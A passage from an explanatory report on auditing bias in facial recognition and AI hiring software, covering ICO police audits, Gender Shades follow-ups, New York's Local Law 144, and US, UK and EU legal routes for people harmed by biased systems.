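*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compliance was weaker for retrospective searches than for live ones. This may be because searches at a desk don't attract protesters and reporters as camera vans in a high street do. Leicestershire Police had been using retrospective searches since a trial in 2015. Its audit gave a reasonable level of assurance overall, but the force was told to document its use of the Police National Database, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*.

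The number of recommendations is a poor measure of how serious the problems were, because some recommendations address legal failings and others give advice on good practice. Five forces are also a small sample, and the ICO deliberately began with early adopters. Other forces may have fewer problems because they use the technology less, or more problems because they have less experience with it. The deputy commissioner noted that a growing number of forces were starting to use live cameras in public for the first time.

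The audits mainly examined whether police forces handled personal data properly, not how often their systems made errors. A force could keep perfect records of where its photographs came from and still not know how many of its matches were wrong, or whether more of the wrong matches were of Black people. Essex Police had paused its cameras over possible bias before the auditors arrived, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

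In November 2026 the government announced an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). William Webster, the existing commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, had already asked the Home Office to consider how regulators could get prompt access to research on bias. Unless the law requires the Home Office and the police to hand over their test results, the new watchdog could be as uninformed as the ICO was.

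## What audits have changed and where they fail

An audit makes a system fairer only if someone who controls the system acts on the result. Three companies released better software after Gender Shades named them. New York City requires audits of hiring software, but nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### The companies named in Gender Shades

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 on newer versions of the same products. They added two companies that the first study had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The programs guessed the wrong sex at these rates:

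| | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, first test | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

Within seven months of the first study, all three companies it examined had released new versions. Their error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, and overall accuracy also improved.

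Amazon and Kairos serve as a rough comparison group, and their high error rates suggest that publicity prompted the companies in the first audit to improve. But the first audit didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The second audit also reused the same photographs, so some of the measured gain may not extend to other faces. Microsoft did describe changes to its training data and testing, which makes a real improvement more likely.

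The fault was also unusually easy to fix because every photograph had one right answer, outsiders could repeat the test cheaply, and each company could replace its software in a single release.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the audit's findings about Rekognition. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made three main objections: the study tested face analysis rather than face recognition, it did not use the 99% confidence threshold that Amazon recommends to police, and it used a version that Amazon had since improved.

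Wood was right that guessing sex does not measure false matches, and ITIF (2019) made the same complaint about the press coverage. AI researchers defended the study in an open letter, replying, according to DevClass, that Raji and Buolamwini had not claimed to measure accuracy and had wanted to show why commercial face software needs testing on combinations of race and sex. But the paper's stated aim was to expose weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products", which made it easy to confuse guessing sex with matching faces. The objection about the threshold is weaker, because Amazon recommends 99% for police searches, not for guessing sex.

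Amazon also tested the newer version on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference between the groups in how accurately it classified sex. With 1,000 women per group, an error rate near 31% would have been obvious. Either the update had fixed most of the problem or Amazon's pictures were easier to classify. Wood gave no error rates, so readers could not tell which.

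For facial recognition, Wood reported no false positives when Amazon searched for parliamentarians' faces among a million others at the 99% threshold. He did not say how many searches Amazon ran, how results differed by race, or what share of true matches such a strict threshold missed. A NIST test could have supplied these figures, but Wood wrote that nobody could download Rekognition to test it outside Amazon's servers.

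The open letter also asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police, as MIT Technology Review reported. POGO, a US group that monitors government, counted 73 signatories.

### The 2020 pauses in police sales

In May 2019 Buolamwini asked Congress to halt police adoption of facial recognition until it had set rules for the technology (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019). Three of the audited companies acted in June 2020. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law governed it. In 2021 Amazon extended its ban indefinitely.

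The announcements came 17 months after the second audit but only weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, setting off protests against racist policing across the United States. The audits gave critics evidence, but the protests better explain the timing.

The pauses also left police free to buy from other suppliers. Neither audit covered Cognitec or Corsight, whose software British police later used. Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon four years after the pauses began.

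### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects people for hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, or DCWP, has enforced it since July 2023. Employers who use such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two:

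- selection rate = applicants the tool advances ÷ applicants it assesses
- impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants (30%) and 45 of 200 Black applicants (22.5%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 22.5 ÷ 30, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

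If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a larger gap among the top scorers. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in both groups, most applicants are white, and Black applicants score 0.2 standard deviations lower on average. The ratio of the Black share to the white share is about 0.84 at the median, above the four-fifths rule of thumb. For an employer who interviews only the top 10%, it is about 0.69.

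The impact ratio also can't show why two groups fare differently, since their qualifications may differ. A name-swap test can isolate the effect of race, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected Black applicants about a quarter more often than otherwise identical white applicants, but its impact ratio would have been about 0.98 because it approved nearly everyone.

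### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, 155 students searched 391 employers' websites for the documents the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use identical software, and only the one that says it relies on the output this heavily needs an audit. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied,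 and 23 said the law did not apply to them. A missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, considers itself exempt or is hiding a bad result, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

Employers have a reason to hide bad results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help somebody bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits did.

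Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Most of the difference from the earlier reports may come from counting audits instead of ratios. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8 and they are scattered at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one.

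Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and such gaps can greatly change an impact ratio. Suppose the tool in the earlier example, which advanced 45 of 200 Black applicants, also screened 100 applicants who did not state their race. If all 100 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 45 ÷ 300, or 15%, and the impact ratio would be 0.5. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.6. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same racial mix as among the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

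Some audits barely tested the product. The law allows invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of audit reports relied on it. In one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator.

### What the Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

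DCWP otherwise waited for complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, 75% of their calls were misrouted. Applicants also rarely know enough to complain, because an employer that decides the law doesn't apply need not tell them about the software.

DCWP has promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, expects stricter enforcement. Better complaint handling would help with employers who admit that the law covers them, but would do little about those who have decided that it doesn't.

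### Who picks the auditor and the scope

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports embarrassing results may lose its next contract. The market is also small. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports.

One remedy is for a regulator to assign auditors. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment in India by Duflo and colleagues, who randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that random assignment alone would be enough. A similar scheme for software would need a levy on developers and enough qualified auditors, and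 each auditor would have to learn an unfamiliar product.

To stop employers from exempting themselves, Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This would cover some tools that hardly affect decisions, but it would also remove the present law's incentive to rely less on the software.

### Access to the system

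Most employers rent their hiring software, so the company that must commission the audit often doesn't hold the model or its training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that Local Law 144 leaves the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Face recognition has the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists notes that vendors generally give no details of their training photographs, and that the collections are so large that they would be hard to audit anyway.

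Gerchick and colleagues suggest that developers let auditors run any test through a secure connection, without handing over the model's internal numbers. An auditor could then vary an applicant's college or dialect and see which part of the system responds. The developer would have to build and staff the connection, and both sides would have to protect applicants' data. Auditors might have to sign confidentiality agreements, which could stop them from publishing their findings.

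### The version that was tested

Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon's software in August 2018 and published the results in January 2019. Amazon had updated the software in November, so it could dismiss the results as out of date. In New York, by contrast, an employer can keep citing an old audit result after the software has changed. Gerchick and colleagues found follow-up audits from 2024 for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Even when there was a follow-up, missing version numbers made it hard to tell whether a changed ratio came from new software or new applicants. Some companies had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

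The simplest fix is a public register that keeps every audit, with the software's version number and the dates of the data. This would cost little. Repeating the audit after each substantial update would cost far more and could delay improvements, including ones that reduce bias.

### How large a gap is too large

Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is arbitrary. A minimum would give regulators something to enforce, but chance could determine whether many tools pass. If a tool's true selection rate is 30% for every group, and an audit covers 1,000 white and 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants will fall below 0.8 by chance about one time in ten. False alarms are even more common when an audit covers several groups.

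New York lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some false findings of bias but also hides any real bias against those groups. Auditors omitted a fifth of the ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous people. Reporting a margin of error for every group would be better, though harder for applicants to understand.

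Companies could also game a fixed minimum by choosing the period, jobs or pool of employers that puts their ratio just above it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm sells audits, name data reliability and the choice of metrics among the law's weak points.

### When nobody has to act

Nothing in Local Law 144 requires an employer to change or withdraw a tool with a bad ratio. Essex Police did respond to a bad result, since the Cambridge study was one of its reasons for pausing its cameras. The force had commissioned the study and could switch the cameras off itself. But Big Brother Watch (2026), which campaigns against the technology, says that 2.5 million people had already had their faces scanned. (The same person may count more than once.)

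Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit before using a tool, and to state who reviewed the results and how the company decides what to change. Registration delays useful software, and a written explanation can become a formality unless somebody checks it. Legal protection for employers who publish bad results could reduce the incentive to hide them, but it might also protect employers who do nothing after publishing.

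A good audit result can also do harm if a company uses it to deflect complaints. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection declared that tools had "passed" even though the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was missing, and it reported no failures in any of its published audits. In written testimony published by House Oversight Committee Democrats, a witness warned that weak standards for face recognition could lead to "checkbox certification", which lets companies call a product fair without considering how customers will use it. Auditors could limit this by stating which version, groups and uses they tested, and what they could not test. A verdict with these limits is less useful for marketing, so companies that choose their own auditor may prefer one who gives a simple pass.

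### Audits of language models

Publishing evidence of bias seems to have had less effect on language models than on the products audited in Gender Shades. Hofmann and colleagues reported bias against African American English (AAE) in 2024, and Törnberg later found it in all 19 of the newer models tested. The two studies used different tests, so they can't show whether the bias shrank, but there was no drop comparable to the fall in Microsoft's error rate from 20.8% to 1.5%.

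One reason may be that developers lack an agreed goal. People disagree about how formal a message in AAE sounds, whereas a program's guess at the sex of a person in a photograph can be marked right or wrong. Treating job applicants equally regardless of their names is a clear goal, and OpenAI's models have improved at it since 2023, but nobody has shown that published audits were the cause.

Language models also change so often that audits quickly go out of date. If a vendor replaces its model every three months and an audit takes two months to publish, the report is current for one month at most. The prompt can change even sooner. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, adding details about the employer raised the racial gap from almost nothing to as much as 12 percentage points, so an audit that left out those details would have cleared a system that discriminated in use.

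Auditors can partly keep up with model updates by publishing a method that others can rerun, instead of a single verdict. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) offers a method for checking whether a chatbot serves speakers of some dialects worse than others. Anyone who can message a chatbot can rerun such tests after each update. Outsiders can't do the same for an employer's private hiring system, because they don't know its prompt. The employer or vendor would have to rerun the test after every change and let an auditor check the records. The auditor should keep some test cases secret so that developers can't train the model to pass them.

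## Who answers in law when a biased system harms someone

Someone harmed by biased software can try to hold the organisation that used it responsible, and sometimes the company that supplied it. Evidence of a racial gap in error rates can decide some of these claims but barely matters in others. The table shows the main legal routes.

| Route | Who answers | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
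| US suit over a wrongful arrest | The officer | Police lacked enough evidence, and earlier law made it clear that the arrest was unlawful |
| The same suit against a city | The city | Its policy, custom or lack of training caused the violation |
| US suit over racial discrimination by police | The officer or city | Usually, that somebody intended to discriminate |
| US suit over unequal effects in hiring | The employer, and possibly its software supplier | A particular practice causes worse results for one group |
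| UK discrimination claim | The employer or public body | A practice puts a racial group at a disadvantage |
| UK challenge under the equality duty | The public body | It did not properly consider the risk of discrimination |

An employer or public body facing a claim about unequal effects can still win by justifying the practice.

### Suing the police over an arrest

In the United States, a federal law called Section 1983 lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. People arrested after a false match usually claim that police violated the Fourth Amendment by arresting them without probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a reasonable officer to believe the person committed the crime. An innocent person can still lose, because the court looks at what the officer knew at the time.

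If a judge signed a warrant, the claimant usually has to show that the officer deliberately or recklessly left out important facts, and that a complete warrant request would not have justified the arrest. Williams made this claim against the Detroit detective, according to the ACLU. Robert Dillon is making it in Florida. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) reports that in a proposed new version of his complaint, filed on 30 November 2026, Dillon also accuses police of withholding contradictory results from other face searches.

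The officer may still have qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. The claimant generally needs earlier court decisions that would have made it clear to any reasonable officer that the conduct was unlawful. Supporters say it would be unfair to make officers pay for breaking a rule that no court had announced. But the first victims of a new technology are likely to have few such decisions to cite. Judges may also grant immunity without deciding whether the conduct was lawful, which leaves the next victim without a precedent.

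Cities do not have qualified immunity, but to hold a city liable, the claimant must show that a policy, a custom or a failure to train caused the violation. Employing the officer is not enough. If the officer had probable cause, the claims against the officer and the city usually both fail. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* describes a drug case in which a federal appeals court gave an officer immunity from a malicious prosecution claim because the officer had probable cause. The court also rejected the claim against the city because there was no constitutional violation.

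### Two courts, two results

Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail in Kentucky after a false face recognition match in a cheque fraud case, and sued the detective. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his ruling that police cannot arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage. He saw "good reason" to think no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio.

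Osorio has not yet won. At this stage a judge assumes Osorio's allegations are true, and the detective denies wrongdoing. A ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts. If the detective appeals and loses, the appeals court's decision would bind federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and officers there would find it much harder to argue the law was unclear.

Porcha Woodruff lost a similar case in Detroit in August 2025. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that the judge concluded her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The main difference from Osorio's case is that a victim had picked Woodruff out of a line-up. The victim said he had spent several hours with the woman he was identifying, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order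 Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Woodruff's case had also reached a later stage, when a judge looks at the evidence and not just the allegations.

The search had returned 73 candidates. One analyst chose Woodruff from the list, and another analyst and a manager approved the choice. When the detective later saw that Woodruff was eight months pregnant, she immediately realised she had the wrong person, yet the charges remained for another 19 days. But the court had to judge the warrant request by what the detective knew when she wrote it. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal and said Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling.

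A line-up can therefore protect an officer in court even if the software's choice of a lookalike made the witness's mistake more likely.

### What settlements have changed

Randal Reid, a Black man from Georgia, spent six days in jail over thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. A detective had identified him with software from Clearview AI, but told the judge only that the identification came from "a credible source". Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the sheriff's office paid $200,000 in 2025 without admitting fault. The office had also obtained warrants against two other people for the same theft, but later withdrew them. After the arrest, a deputy chief reminded commanders that a match was only a lead.

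Robert Williams won changes to police rules as well as money. Detroit paid him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports. The terms are in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024):

- Police may search only for suspects in violent crimes and first-degree home invasions. The watch theft that led to Williams's arrest would not qualify.
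- Analysts must reject unsuitable probe images, and a second examiner and a supervisor must approve any lead.
- A match and a line-up together cannot justify an arrest. Police need further independent and reliable evidence.
- Police cannot hold a line-up based on a match alone, show it to someone who did not witness the crime, or include the photograph that the software found.
- A warrant request must include the report on the match, with the original probe image, any edits to it and anything that makes the result less reliable.
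- Police must audit every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023.

The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and Detroit cannot weaken these protections before then. They are stricter than the constitution as the judge applied it to Woodruff. Police arrested her mainly because of a match and a line-up, and the settlement now forbids arrests on that basis.

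If the audit finds an arrest made without independent evidence, police must notify the prosecutor, but the audit clause does not require them to tell the person they arrested. That person may never learn that they have grounds for a claim.

A settlement also leaves no court ruling for later claimants to cite. According to Kamani (2026), Michael Oliver, another Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, received $110,000 in 2024 to settle *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. The city had argued in a motion that he could not prove a policy or custom caused his arrest, but it withdrew the motion before a judge ruled. The payment doesn't establish whether the city was legally responsible.

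### Why race seldom decides these cases

The Fourth Amendment requires enough evidence for an arrest, whatever the suspect's race. A separate claim of racial discrimination under the US Constitution requires proof that an official meant to discriminate. Software has no intentions, and a detective who trusts biased software may not have meant to discriminate.

Poor investigation is also easier to prove than bias in the software. A plaintiff can use a phone record to show that police failed to check an alibi, but needs more than a single false match to show that the software makes more errors about Black people. Reid's lawyers argued that racial bias probably contributed to the error, but the case settled before any court ruled on that. When Woodruff lost her case, none of her five remaining claims concerned discrimination.

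State law may offer another route. Williams also sued under Michigan's civil rights act, according to MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, but his settlement left that claim untested too.

Error rates by race could still help a claimant who never alleges discrimination. The British test of Cognitec's software showed that a match can be far less reliable for a Black woman than for a White person at the same threshold. A lawyer could use this to argue that the match was too weak to support an arrest. The claimant would need results for the software, threshold and database that police used, and only the police or their supplier may have them.

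### When a software supplier counts as an employer

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday and received no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025), a legal blog. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

US employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday was not hiring for these jobs itself. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's case to proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the three federal laws Mobley relied on include agents in their definition of "employer". The reasoning is that an employer can't escape the law by handing its hiring decisions to somebody else. A company that only supplied a spreadsheet would not count as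 an agent, because it would take no part in the decisions.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, but kept the claim of disparate impact, the legal idea that a neutral-looking practice can discriminate by its unequal effects. Under Title VII, the federal law against racial discrimination at work, such a case has three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes worse results for a racial group.
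2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful practice with less unequal effects.

The first step usually requires statistics. If *p* is the share of all applicants selected, and the two groups contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, then:

- gap in standard deviations = difference in selection rates ÷ √(*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

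Courts often treat a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as unlikely to be chance. If an employer's software advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 45 of 200 Black applicants, the gap is 2.1 standard deviations. With half as many applicants in each group and the same selection rates, it would be 1.5. A single employer may therefore have too few applicants for them to prove a gap that would be obvious across all the software supplier's customers, so whether applicants can sue as a group matters a great deal.

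An employer can't fix the problem by lowering the cutoff score for the disadvantaged group, because Title VII bars different cutoffs by race on employment tests. Title VII also protects white applicants, so a model that favours Black names creates a legal risk.

### Where the Workday case stands

The case is best known for its age claim, but Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that the race claim is also continuing. In May 2025 Lin let other applicants aged 40 and over join a collective action, a type of group lawsuit in which each person has to opt in. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports that she relied on the allegation that Workday applied one policy to all applicants. She decided that their claims were similar enough to notify people about the case, but she did not decide whether the software was biased.

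In 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that applicants, unlike employees, could not bring disparate impact claims about age, a view two federal appeals courts had taken, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal before the case ended. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* also lists a June ruling that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data because lawyer-client confidentiality protected it. Such protection may encourage companies to test their products candidly, but applicants may then have to prove a disparity that the supplier has already measured.

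On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to stop applicants suing as a group. The proposed classes now cover race, sex, age and disability, and could include millions of people. More than 15,000 have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the lawsuit concerns three features, built by two companies, that each customer can choose to switch on. It also says that recruiters make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined.

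These objections are serious because a group claim needs a practice that the whole group faced. But one of Workday's comparisons is weak. Workday says the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. People who join a lawsuit about rejection will report rejections from both kinds of employer. A better test would compare the share of applicants of each race that the same employers rejected before and after switching the feature on.

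Workday's best argument against liability is that it can't control how thousands of customers set up and use its product. The applicants' best reply is that only the supplier can fix a flaw in software that all those customers share. The strength of each argument depends partly on whether recruiters looked at applicants the software ranked low. Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

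### Federal retreat and state laws

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. It cited its guidance on AI and unequal effects, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law.

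The order did not repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue. But a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, while the EEOC can investigate an employer and demand its data. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintentional racial disparities in programmes it funds, including many police forces. Individuals could not sue under those rules after 2001, so federal enforcement was the main way to apply them.

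The administration argues that fear of disparate impact claims pushes employers to balance their workforce by race, and that doing so is itself discrimination. Employers have a defence if a practice is necessary for the job, though proving it can be expensive. But software can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it to, so a law limited to intentional discrimination would leave out much of the bias that tests of AI detect.

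Some states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell people when they use AI in hiring. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring and require employers to keep the data for four years. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but sets no limit on how much results may differ between groups.

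States have also moved to restrict how police use facial recognition. Since 2024, Maryland has required independent evidence in addition to a match to establish probable cause. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has approved a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

### The European Union's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act sets rules in advance, so a regulator can act before anybody proves harm. Since February 2025 it has banned most police use of live facial recognition in public places. Police may still use it to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. For these uses they need a national law that permits them and authorisation from a court or independent authority.

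The Act classes most other systems that identify people by their faces, and software that screens job applicants, as "high-risk". Their developers must examine training data for bias, test accuracy and provide for human oversight. Two people must separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, though countries can exempt police. Employers must tell applicants when they use screening software.

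These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not know exactly how to comply because the technical standards were not ready. The delay gives employers and police another 16 months to use these systems without those safeguards. Systems already on the market can remain exempt for longer if their design does not change significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

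The Act gives an injured person a right to complain to a regulator but no right to compensation. They have to seek compensation under data protection law or national discrimination law.

### The UK's equality duty

British law makes it easier than US law to challenge police over unintended bias. Under the Equality Act 2010, a person can challenge, without having to prove intent, a practice of an employer or public body that puts their racial group at an unjustified disadvantage. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, brought a discrimination case against Uber Eats, which had removed him from its app after failed face checks. He settled for a payment in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the software was biased.

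Public bodies also have an equality duty to consider, before and while they use a system, how to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), Ed Bridges challenged the force's live face recognition, which had probably scanned him twice. The Court of Appeal ruled the scanning unlawful because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, the force's data protection assessment was inadequate, and the force had breached its equality duty.

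The court held that the force broke the law by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was in fact biased. The supplier had refused to reveal details of its training data, which the court accepted might be commercially understandable but held did not excuse the force. So a claimant can win such a case without knowing the error rates. But the duty concerns how a public body reaches its decision, so a force that tests its software, finds a gap in error rates and considers it properly may still be allowed to use the software.

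Despite the ruling, police chiefs did not learn of the racial bias in the national custody database's search algorithm until September 2024, about three years after it came into use.

On 4 November 2026 the government promised a law specifically for these technologies. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies, and measures to make private use more consistent with them. A new independent body would take over the existing oversight roles and have the power to enforce standards. Parliament has not yet passed these high-level proposals into law. Until it does, police remain subject to the equality duty, data protection law and human rights law.

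### Ban, restrict or set standards

The ACLU of Michigan argues that the best protection is to ban police use of face recognition, as Boston, Minneapolis and San Francisco have done, and regards Detroit's rules as the next best option. The strongest argument for a ban is that written rules keep failing. According to Osorio's complaint, his local police force already had a policy that officers should treat a match only as a lead. It is also easier for outsiders to check whether police use a technology at all than whether officers investigated each match properly.

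The case for banning police use of face recognition depends on how many crimes would go unsolved and what police would do instead. If they relied more on witnesses looking at mugshots, they might make as many wrongful arrests, with a similar racial pattern. Settling this would require comparing similar investigations with and without face recognition, including how many innocent people were arrested in each group. Counting known wrongful arrests would not be enough.

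Strict conditions would let police keep using the technology for serious crimes, where a missed lead can do the most harm. Detroit's requirement for independent evidence also protects people of any race who happen to resemble the culprit, so it would help even if the software had no racial bias. The case for strict conditions depends on whether officers obey the rules and how many good leads they lose by doing so. Detroit's audit could show how often officers made arrests without other evidence before the reforms, and a second audit of later cases would show whether those arrests had stopped.

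The third option is to set accuracy standards and let any police force use software that meets them. The technology has clear benefits. In 2025, police recaptured an escaped New Orleans detainee after a face recognition hit, Biometric Update reports. Some algorithms have much smaller racial gaps than others, so a standard could remove the worst products while keeping those benefits. The standard would have to cover each group's error rates at the threshold, database size and image quality that police use.

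This position depends on whether software that is accurate in laboratory tests is also accurate in the field, and on how much its use grows. If better software cuts false matches per search by 90% and police search ten times as often, the total number of false matches stays the same. An accuracy standard also doesn't control whom officers scan or whose photographs they keep.

Lawmakers can combine strict conditions with standards, as Washington State did in 2020. Its law requires suppliers to let outsiders test their facial recognition software for unfair differences between groups, and bars police from treating a match as the sole basis for probable cause.
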